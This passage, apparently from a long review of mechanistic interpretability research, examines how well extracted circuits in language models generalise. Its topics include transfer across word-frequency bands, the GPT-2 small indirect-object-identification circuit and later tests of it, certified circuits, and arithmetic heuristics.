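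It is less clear which edges produced these gains. The paper defines band-specific edges as those selected in only one condition, and reports that these edges close almost none of the difference between the universal core and the full circuit. But in every model, the gain on the same band equals that entire difference. The reported gains therefore seem to be for all the edges in a band's circuit outside the core. If so, they still show that whole circuits transfer, but they don't isolate the effect of the edges unique to one band.

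Another result supports the conclusion without this ambiguity. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core was missing. This larger shared core does nearly everything that the separate circuits do. It includes the induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. By contrast, most edges selected in only one condition appeared in just one of that condition's three extractions.

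The researchers also ran interchange interventions, in which they took the whole vector at the last position while the model processed a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, at the most effective layer, the output switched to the inserted prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This shows that the answers end up in a common format, but not that the model finds them in the same way. The most effective layer was late in the network, in some models the last, and by then the vector already contains the answer, so the swap would work even if the model had found rare and common words differently.

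The one consistent effect of frequency was that when the researchers decoded the model's prediction after each layer, it settled later for rare words. The delay was about 29% of the network's depth in the largest model, and its cause is unknown. The same circuit could still handle all the frequency bands despite this delay, but it may not use the same layers for the same work in each band.

### How small a difference the test can detect

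The transfer test uses 225 test prompts per dataset and three datasets per condition, so it can miss small effects. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band, that advantage must be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

The test found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the choice of replacement values, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts. But in the three largest models, zeros reduced the gains on every band to nearly nothing, which left little to compare. Only Pythia-160M kept a sizeable gain, which was 12.7 points both on the same band and on the others. With averages as replacements, the largest model gained 14.1 points on the same band and 9.3 on the others, but the difference was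 not significant. The study makes a large difference between the bands unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one or a separate route that the model uses on one prompt in a hundred.

### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

Much of the disagreement between studies of circuits may come from how they run the circuits they find. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and ACDC keeps one of those 50 edges. In edge-level evaluation, that edge carries the real signal and the other 49 carry corrupted values. In source-level evaluation, all 50 carry the real signal, because at least one of the head's edges is in the circuit.

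In the largest model, the universal core scored about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate whole components. This is a reasonable way to test whether a set of heads and MLP blocks is sufficient for a task, but it doesn't test claims about particular connections and can hide that two circuits use different connections.

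### A task with two real mechanisms

To check that the test could detect a difference, the researchers built a case where they knew there was one. They trained ten four-layer transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the network has to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. After the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the query in a table it memorised during training.

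Seven of the ten networks learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the lookup, while ablating the MLP blocks there did the reverse. The researchers established this before they ran ACDC. They then repeated the transfer test on those six networks.

Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, where the gain was about −6% of the gain on their own rule. Across the frequency bands, the corresponding figure was 81% to 97%. The test can therefore detect two mechanisms when they use different parts of the network. Two mechanisms that share most of their parts would be harder to detect, and the control provides little evidence about whether the test could do so.

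### The same test on verb agreement

The researchers repeated the main tests with subject-verb agreement, where a model has to choose "is" or "are" when a noun closer to the verb differs in number from the subject. They could match word lengths in only three of the bands. Band-specific edges helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own, and edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on the band they came from, by 1.9 points.

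Some of the apparent specialisation did not recur. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and circuits for common nouns transferred better in four of the five models. Rare-word circuits probably did better on the copying task because of their size.

The prompts used different nouns but the same sentence form. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found agreement circuits for two groups of templates. A similar transfer test could help show whether those circuits also implement one mechanism.

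### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can list every candidate explanation instead of relying on whichever one an algorithm returns. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network that computes the exclusive or of two binary inputs and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to interpret each one's neurons as logic gates. A single neuron can have several interpretations, depending on the activation above which it counts as "on". Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only the second is 1, 0.5 when only the first is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.2, the neuron computes "or". With 0.7 it computes "and", and with 0.45 its output matches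 the first input. The researchers kept every combination of interpretations that was consistent from layer to layer, and found an average of 535.8 per subnetwork.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for exclusive or: "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They searched the network for places where the activations matched the intermediate steps of a formula under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

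Some of this abundance comes from the method of counting. A circuit with one useless connection added, for instance, counts as another circuit. The network also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few observations to rule out interpretations. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

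All these explanations predict the right output for every input but disagree about the intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues point out that the disagreement may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. For someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out.

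### Circuits that change with the sample

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits in larger models depend on the sample of prompts. They first looked at how individual edges in GPT-2 small affect the task of naming the right person in a sentence. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, so an edge that is important on average may have little effect on a particular prompt.

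Exact measurements are slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which show how the output would respond to a very small change. With one common method, edge attribution patching, the standard deviation of the estimates often exceeded their mean. This spread includes noise from the estimation as well as real variation between prompts.

The researchers then extracted circuits from 100 resampled versions of each dataset, in which some prompts were repeated and others were missing. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56 across three tasks and three models, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Oddly, reusing the old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones, perhaps partly because a resampled dataset contains fewer distinct prompts. The averages also cover different tasks, since the researchers did not paraphrase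 the agreement prompts.

The extraction method's settings also affected which edges a circuit contained. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the researchers compared seven combinations of settings on a task that requires completing a year so that it falls after one already mentioned. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, yet their overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. As in the copying results, circuits with different edges performed similarly.

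The same model's circuits for naming a person had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits mostly fail, differences between them are not evidence for several valid explanations. In the copying study, however, every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Circuits from different datasets in the same band could share as little as a fifth of their edges and still perform equally well on each other's prompts.

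### Certified Circuits

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the components that appear whichever prompts the researcher uses. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) make 1,000 reduced copies of a dataset, deleting each example with probability p, and run an ordinary extraction method on each copy. They include a component in the certified circuit if it appears in more than a proportion τ of the resulting circuits, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ. The method makes no decision about the remaining components, which are also left out of the final circuit.

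The guarantee concerns changes to the dataset. With 99.9% confidence, it covers any combination of up to r additions, deletions and substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the settings used for image models, the expression is 1.17, so r is 1.

If someone replaces one example, there is a 0.6 probability that the random deletion removes that example anyway, and the extraction method then runs on the same data as before. So the replacement can change the outcome in at most 40% of cases. A component that appeared in 95% of circuits must still appear in at least 55%, which is a majority.

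The theorem states that the method's decision about the component stays the same, but the formula seems to support a slightly weaker claim. A component that falls from 95% to 55% still has a majority, but it no longer passes the 95% threshold, so the method would make no decision about it. The calculation does rule out an included component becoming excluded, or the reverse.

In either form, the guarantee is about which components the procedure selects. It does not ensure that the circuit matches the model on new inputs, or that it is the only circuit that would work. It also does not cover a large change in the kind of input. If a dataset contains 1,000 agreement prompts from one template, replacing even 59 of them (the largest radius that Anani and colleagues report) leaves a dataset that comes almost entirely from that template. The formal verification by Hadad and colleagues instead holds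 the circuit fixed and covers small changes to its inputs.

The experiments suggest that certification has some practical benefit beyond the guarantee. On the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, the best certified circuit used 1% of the edges, compared with 4% for the ordinary method, and both answered every prompt correctly. On a harder version of the naming task with shifted prompts, certification raised accuracy from 85% to 91%.

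The image results are harder to interpret, although they look more impressive. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% while the full network scored 7%. Each circuit was specific to one class, such as crocodiles, and the researchers tested it only on pictures of that class, so a crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. The gap between the scores also means that the circuits do not reproduce what the full network does with those pictures.

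### Passing every test with the wrong explanation

Interventions can fail to expose a wrong explanation if the inputs are too similar in some respect. Suppose a program takes two binary inputs, copies the first to an internal variable, and copies that variable to the output. The second input has no effect. Suppose also that the researcher only sees inputs where the two are equal, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

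The researcher proposes that the program copies the second input to the internal variable and then to the output. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), the proposal predicts every value correctly. Interventions on the internal variable don't reveal the mistake either. If the researcher sets it to 1 while the inputs are (0, 0), the output becomes 1, as the proposal predicts. For each of the two input pairs, the researcher can leave the variable alone, set it to 0, or set it to 1, and the proposal passes all six tests. By the usual definition, it is a valid causal abstraction, meaning a simpler model whose variables respond to interventions as the program's do.

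| Inputs | Output predicted by the proposal | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Explanations that hold only for some inputs are often useful, since a network may have learned a method that works on nearly all the inputs it meets and fails on a few contrived ones. Adding the condition "when the two inputs are equal" makes this proposal's predictions correct, but the proposal is still wrong about which input is the cause, even on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

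Another reply, based on Goodman's problem, is that without further assumptions no method can rule out a program that behaves differently on the next input. This is true, but it is only a partial defence of the test, because the relevant evidence here is inside the program. If the researcher ran (0, 0) and replaced only the first input with its value from (1, 1), the output would change to 1, although the proposal implies that the first input is irrelevant. A rule about justifying omitted parts would require this kind of check. Someone who insists on the restricted domain may object that the modified run amounts to the input (1, 0), which never occurs. Whether to allow such runs depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the program or only to predict its behaviour on familiar inputs.

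The copying prompts are similarly restricted, because the word to be copied is always the sixth. A model could find the earlier occurrence of the last few words and copy what came next, or it could check whether the last five words repeat the first five and, if so, output the sixth. These rules give the same answer on every prompt in every band, so transfer between bands cannot distinguish them. The researchers also tried removing the ten intervening words, but the target was still sixth. The weights provide better evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that heads that attend like induction heads are better matched than other heads in the same layers to read the output of earlier heads that attend to the preceding token. The general copying rule needs that connection wherever the repeated passage begins. Prompts that start the passage at the tenth or twentieth word would test the rule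 directly.

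## Naming the right person in a sentence: a well-known circuit tested on new inputs

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small does it, and their explanation became a standard test case for research on circuits. Other teams have since tested the explanation on new sentences, with new interventions and new scoring methods, and some parts held more widely than others.

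### Three steps and 26 attention heads

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [place], [B] gave a [object] to". They used both orders of the names in the first clause and filled the gaps from fixed lists. In every prompt, the subject's name (John) appears twice and the recipient's name (Mary) appears once. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the subject's 99.3% of the time, and the average margin was 3.56. (The 92% that Mueller and colleagues measured came from other prompts.)

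According to their explanation, the network follows a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The proposed circuit uses 26 of them:

| Type of head | Number | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
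| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name repeats |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal by way of the word after the first "John" |
| Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
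| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues traced this circuit backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's signal along only one route, for example directly to the logits but not through later heads. The replacement values came from sentences with three different names. They also used the weights to calculate what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five candidates in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

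The inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name repeats and one for where that name first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the run on the original sentence. Swapping the two names in the first clause, for instance, preserved the name signal but reversed the position signal. The table shows the resulting margin in favour of the recipient.

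| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These figures roughly fit the formula

margin = 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated and reversed name signals. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name itself. To "remove John", the network mainly avoids the place where the repeated name first appeared.

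### Enough to do the task, but not complete

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept a margin of 3.10, or 87% of the full network's. They left the MLP blocks in place and did not analyse them, although the network can't do the task if every MLP block after the first is ablated.

A circuit can score well on this test even if it leaves out a second route to the same answer. Wang and colleagues noticed such a route when they ablated all three name movers and the margin fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore required the circuit and the network to stay similar after losing the same heads. For a set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

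|F(circuit without K) − F(network without K)|

where F is the average margin. The score was small for ten random sets and for each type of head in the table. But when they built up sets one head at a time, always choosing the head that increased the score most, they found scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the network's original margin. The network therefore has other ways to do the task that the circuit lacks. More random sets might have missed them too, since the damaging ones combined heads of several types in no obvious pattern.

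### Sentences in which both names repeat

The three-step algorithm implies that the network should have trouble if the recipient's name also repeats, since no name is left to choose. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives her something. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of the passages. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this fell to 0.4%, so the repetition of Mary caused the errors, not the extra sentence. The prediction was successful, but the algorithm doesn't explain how the network still ranked the right name higher 77% of the time.

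In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the network and Wang and colleagues' circuit on 400 prompts they had written. 200 of the prompts mention Mary twice, because a remark such as "Mary was happy" comes before John's gift, and the other 200 mention her three times.

| Prompts | Network's margin | Circuit's margin | Circuit as a share of network |
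|---|---|---|---|
| Original kind | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the full network on sentences where the circuit's supposed algorithm should fail. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John". In the full network, these heads also respond at the second "Mary", but the ablation replaces that response with an average. The rest of the circuit then receives the signal that John repeats but not the signal that Mary does, so it avoids John and gives the right answer.

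In the full network, one inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". A researcher has to know which name is the subject before choosing which position to keep in the circuit, so that choice already reveals the answer. The original prompts could not have exposed this problem because they repeat only one name.

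To find out how the network itself handles these sentences, Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching and found that the same 26 heads mattered. They added ten connections to the original 110 for prompts with two Marys and 20 for prompts with three. The ten let the duplicate-token and previous-token heads also respond to the second Mary. The new circuits kept 77% and 78% of the network's margin, respectively. For the prompts with two Marys, the additions lowered the circuit's margin from 2.72 to 1.62. This made the circuit worse at the task but a more realistic description of the network, which also has difficulty with these sentences.

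Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This seems right for the heads and their roles, but not for the rule "remove every repeated name", which leaves no answer when both names repeat. Something else must favour Mary. Two of the inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full network, and one of the previous-token heads favours whichever name came first. The network also does better when the recipient comes first. These are clues to a different rule, but nobody has yet worked out what it is.

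The network's outputs alone would not show how it chooses the name. John is the last name mentioned in all of these sentences, old and new, so the rule "choose the name that was not mentioned last" would always give the right answer. Wang and colleagues' interventions show that the network uses the position of the first "John", which is evidence that it does not rely on this rule alone.

### Objects that should not matter

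The algorithm involves only names. If it fully described the network, replacing "drink" with "necklace" would not change which parts of the network matter. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, found signs that it does. They paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 prompts that supplied replacement values. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the circuit's, then examined the pairs with the largest divergence.

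The average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. If the network gave a word a probability of 100% and the circuit gave it 0.6%, the divergence would be about 5.1. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. For a circuit that performs another task, choosing a year later than one already mentioned, the divergence never exceeded 5.31. Its worst cases arose because the original year allowed few valid answers while the replacement year allowed many.

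The IOI figures exaggerate the circuit's faults in two ways. KL divergence covers every word in the vocabulary, whereas Wang and colleagues set out to explain only the choice between two names. A circuit could choose the right name every time and still score badly because it gave too little probability to "the". The test also combined prompts more freely than the original study did. The replacement values could come from a sentence with a different object and place, so they could carry information about a kiss when the original sentence was about a drink. These choices make the typical divergence hard to interpret, but they don't explain why two particular objects kept appearing among the worst cases.

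Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many samples are needed for a claim about bad cases. Suppose a researcher wants an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the divergence, the value that only 1% of inputs exceed. To allow for bad luck, the researcher can use a slightly higher percentile of the sample. With n independent samples, a true percentile p and a safety margin ε, the bound is valid with probability

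P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1)

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the 99th percentile and a margin of half a percentage point, 1,049 samples give 95% confidence. For the 99.9th percentile, a margin of 0.05 points and 99.9% confidence, it takes 31,236. If the researcher uses the largest value in the sample, the formula becomes 1 − p^n, the same calculation as for the earlier bounds on failure rates. As there, sampling can bound a high percentile but not the worst case.

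GPT-2 small itself has trouble with another object, "the keys". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran the network on 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about the keys and on 19 of the other 255. In five samples of prompts, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93%. Their scoring is much stricter than Wang and colleagues', because it counts any first word other than the right name as a failure. If the network continued "gave the keys to" with "the", that would count as a failure even if it still preferred Mary to John. The result therefore doesn't show that keys make the network confuse the two people.

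An intervention did not support one plausible explanation for these failures, that the network had confused door keys with encryption keys. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. The feature most strongly associated with failure was 56 times as active in failed prompts, and its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys, which suggested the confusion. When they removed the feature, accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of rising. In the other four samples, a different feature had the strongest association.

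### Reproducing the network's mistakes

A circuit that explains the network's behaviour should also reproduce the network's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on IOI by measuring how often circuits chose the same name as the network, separately for prompts the network got right and prompts it got wrong. GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong. With averages as replacement values, Wang and colleagues' circuit and circuits from three automated methods chose the same name as the network on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

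Wang and colleagues' circuit agrees with the network on 99.5% of the prompts the network gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. This difference hardly affects the score for the whole dataset, where the circuit agrees with the network on about 98.8% of prompts. A program that always named the right person would agree slightly more often, on 99.1% of prompts, but would reproduce none of the network's errors.

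Circuits may reproduce errors less often than correct answers because errors are close calls, where a small inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers on which the network's preference was equally weak. This removed much of the gap on some other tasks, but for IOI a gap remained with every circuit and type of ablation they reported. Giving errors half of the total weight during an automated search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

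The type of ablation also made a large difference. Miller and colleagues had already shown how sensitive circuit scores are to this choice, and the figures for Wang and colleagues' circuit show why a single score can mislead:

| Replacement values | Faithfulness | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Values from another prompt | 0.64 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
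| Constants chosen to match the network's predictions | 0.91 | about 100% | 10.0% |

With values from another prompt, the circuit reproduces more of the network's errors, but it also gives wrong answers to more prompts that the network gets right. Tossing a coin would reproduce half of the errors, since there are only two names to choose from, so a high figure in the last column is informative only if the figure beside it is also high.

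Researchers still need to look at errors separately when they use formal statistics. According to Zhang and colleagues, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests of whether a circuit preserves the network's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether the circuit is minimal. Such tests can show that a result is unlikely to be due to chance. But if they test an average over all prompts, the 0.9% on which the network fails will have little effect on that average.

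Zhang and colleagues then searched for the circuit's missing parts among 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one kind of position, and selected 63. On 26,000 new prompts, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the network's 225 errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, and shifting the circuit's output towards the subject's name reproduced 20%. So the selected additions carry information about which sentences the network will get wrong.

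By the usual standard, the improvement is tiny. The larger circuit reproduces 137 more of the network's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000. It is also more than three times the size of the original, a serious drawback for anyone who wants a short explanation. The additions are needed to understand when the network will fail, but not how it usually succeeds.

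The 137 newly reproduced errors also help explain why objects matter. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read at the object's position in "gave a snack to" with the information from "gave a bone to". This restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the experiment with the inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, so the object can change how strongly the inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the subject. In another experiment, they inserted the altered inhibition signal from the larger circuit into the original one. The original name movers then chose the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases.

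These experiments support the roles that Wang and colleagues gave to the inhibition heads and name movers. The mistake was to assume that the inhibition signal depends only on the names. Zhang and colleagues also found a smaller effect, in which five heads in the first layer alter the representation of the recipient's name. Passing this change on to the name movers was enough to reproduce 35 of the errors. They did not establish which property of an object makes the network more likely to fail.

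### A separate circuit for each prompt

The circuits above come from averages over many prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs only one run of the network and no second prompt.

The method explains why a head attends from one position to another. Before conversion into a weight, the attention score is

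score = xᵀ Ω y

where x is the vector at the position that is looking, y is the vector at the position it looks at, and Ω is a matrix from the head's weights. Each vector is the sum of what earlier components have added to it, and Ω splits into a set of paired directions. One can therefore write the score as a sum of contributions, each from one earlier component along one direction. ACC++ removes the most important contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The contributions it had to remove are the signals that caused the head to attend there. It then repeats the analysis on the heads that sent those signals.

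Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings, keeping only those the network answered correctly. They grouped the resulting circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of small clusters, grouped by wording. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for different languages shared components but often used different signals.

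In GPT-2 small, many signals were the same for both name orders. The main difference was at one name mover, where the incoming signals for the two orders pointed in partly opposite directions. A language model wrote short descriptions of the signals. When the recipient came second ("Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"), four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, the descriptions were of more general cues, such as repetition in parallel structures. Franco and colleagues conclude that the same name mover relies on different upstream mechanisms for the two orders.

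The difference in signals alone doesn't establish this. If the network tells the names apart by position, the signal has to change when the names change places, and a single variable with two opposite values would produce signals in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues' table supports this simpler reading. When they swapped the names in the first clause and inserted the resulting inhibition signal into the original sentence, the average margin changed from 3.55 to −0.99. The name movers could therefore use a signal produced under one name order while processing the other, and it pointed them to the wrong name, as a shared position variable would.

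However, heads could compute the signal differently for each order and still send it in a common format, and the descriptions that Franco and colleagues collected suggest that they might. These descriptions are uncertain evidence, since only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples reliably better than random text. As with the circuits for copying repeated words, a difference in connections doesn't show whether the mechanism also differs. To settle this, researchers would have to swap the earlier signals between the two orders, not just the output of the inhibition heads.

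### A shared description in a few dimensions

If the connections change but the variable stays the same, a description of the variable may generalise better than a list of heads. Schiffman looked for such a description in six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. As with modular addition, he searched each network's activity for a core, meaning a few directions that are sufficient and necessary for the task.

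At the last position, he found a core of 7 to 21 dimensions, depending on the model, that was enough to do the task. Reversing this core reversed the answer. But when he removed it, the networks still mostly named the right person, so the rest of their activity must have carried the answer too. He then used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats to look for a pair of cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last position. The smallest pairs of cores that were both sufficient and necessary had between 16 and 143 dimensions in total.

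Schiffman tested these pairs on new sentence frames and 40 new names. He measured how reliably each model's preference between the names distinguished prompts with different answers. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfectly reversed. With only the two cores left in place, every model scored above 0.99. Reversing either core alone gave scores below 0.07, and removing both gave scores from 0.53 to 0.69. Removing both cores gave similar scores on Wang and colleagues' prompts, from 0.52 to 0.71.

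He also fitted a linear map from the core at the repeated name to the core at the end, using runs without interventions. When he later swapped the activity at the repeated name, the map predicted 61% to 87% of the change at the end. After he aligned the activity of different models, a map from one model predicted 60% of the change in a second model on average, compared with 77% for that second model's own map.

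This still supports a more modest general claim, that information about which name repeats gathers at the second occurrence, travels to the last position in a small number of dimensions, and determines the answer there. The claim held for sentence frames that were not used to find the cores, and it does not depend on which heads carry the information. It also does not simply follow from the task, as much of the result for modular addition did, because a network could have compared all the names from the last position without using the second "John" as an intermediate step.

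The cores don't show how the network detects the repetition or whether it does so in the same way for both name orders. They could also score above 0.99 and still miss most of the network's errors, because the network gets less than 1% of the original prompts wrong. And the method, like the original circuit, requires the researcher to pick out "the repeated name" in advance. If both names repeat, the description doesn't specify which one should determine the answer.

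### The version of the claim that survives

The best-supported claim about GPT-2 small covers sentences that name two people and repeat only the subject's name. In these sentences, a signal from the second occurrence of that name reaches the inhibition heads, which steer the name movers towards the other person. This mechanism accounts for most of the average margin between the two names and nearly all of the correct choices. The heads also play these roles in sentences where the recipient's name repeats, once the circuit includes the additional connections.

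The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that GPT-2 small names the right person by removing every repeated name, whatever the sentence. The network often succeeds when this rule gives no answer, and objects that the rule ignores can make the network fail. Wang and colleagues' own search showed that the list of 26 heads is incomplete even for the original prompts. How far these findings apply to other variants of the task is a separate question.

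More prompts from the 15 templates could never have produced a sentence in which both names repeat, but the network's errors were in the data from the start. At an error rate of 0.7%, the 100,000 prompts on which Wang and colleagues measured accuracy included about 700 errors. A million prompts would have included about 7,000 and left the average unchanged. Researchers had to score the errors separately to learn that the circuit did not account for most of them, and had to intervene on the signals from the object to learn why.

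The surviving claim needs a similar test in sentences where both names repeat. Researchers could exchange the activity at the second "John" between prompts, then separately at the second "Mary", and measure how much each exchange changes the answer. If the exchange at "John" changes the answer much more, researchers would need to find out what besides repetition distinguishes "John", since both names repeat.

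## Addition and entity tracking: one task, several mechanisms

A network may use several mechanisms for what people regard as a single task, even one as simple as adding two small whole numbers. Researchers disagreed about which algorithm the networks trained only on modular addition used, but they disagree about whether language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text, use a single algorithm.

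### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough to be single tokens. In Llama3-8B, the operands and answers ran from 0 to 1,000, which allows about 500,000 additions. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer there. On prompts the model answers correctly, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations.

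Nikankin and colleagues then looked inside the MLP blocks. Each block has thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Only 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, were needed for high faithfulness. Many of these respond to simple patterns, which the researchers call heuristics. One neuron is most active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a single operand, for instance when it is even, and often pass this information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers. On their account, the model answers 158 because many neurons each raise its logit slightly, though none of them could identify the answer alone.

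A program compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that fit each pattern, and assigned the neuron to a pattern if the overlap exceeded 60%. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. When the researchers switched off all the neurons assigned to one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fit that pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and generally fell less on other prompts.

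They also used a prompt's operands and correct answer to predict which neurons would matter for it. Switching off those neurons reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is good evidence for the account, because it shows that the neurons' descriptions can be used to identify which ones matter for individual sums.

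The account explains the model's mistakes less well. If Llama3-8B fails when too few heuristics apply, the sums it gets wrong should match fewer neurons than the ones it gets right, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, they matched more. The neurons did contribute slightly less to the correct answer's logit when the model was wrong, but that is close to restating the error and doesn't explain why it happened on those sums.

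### Adding on a helix

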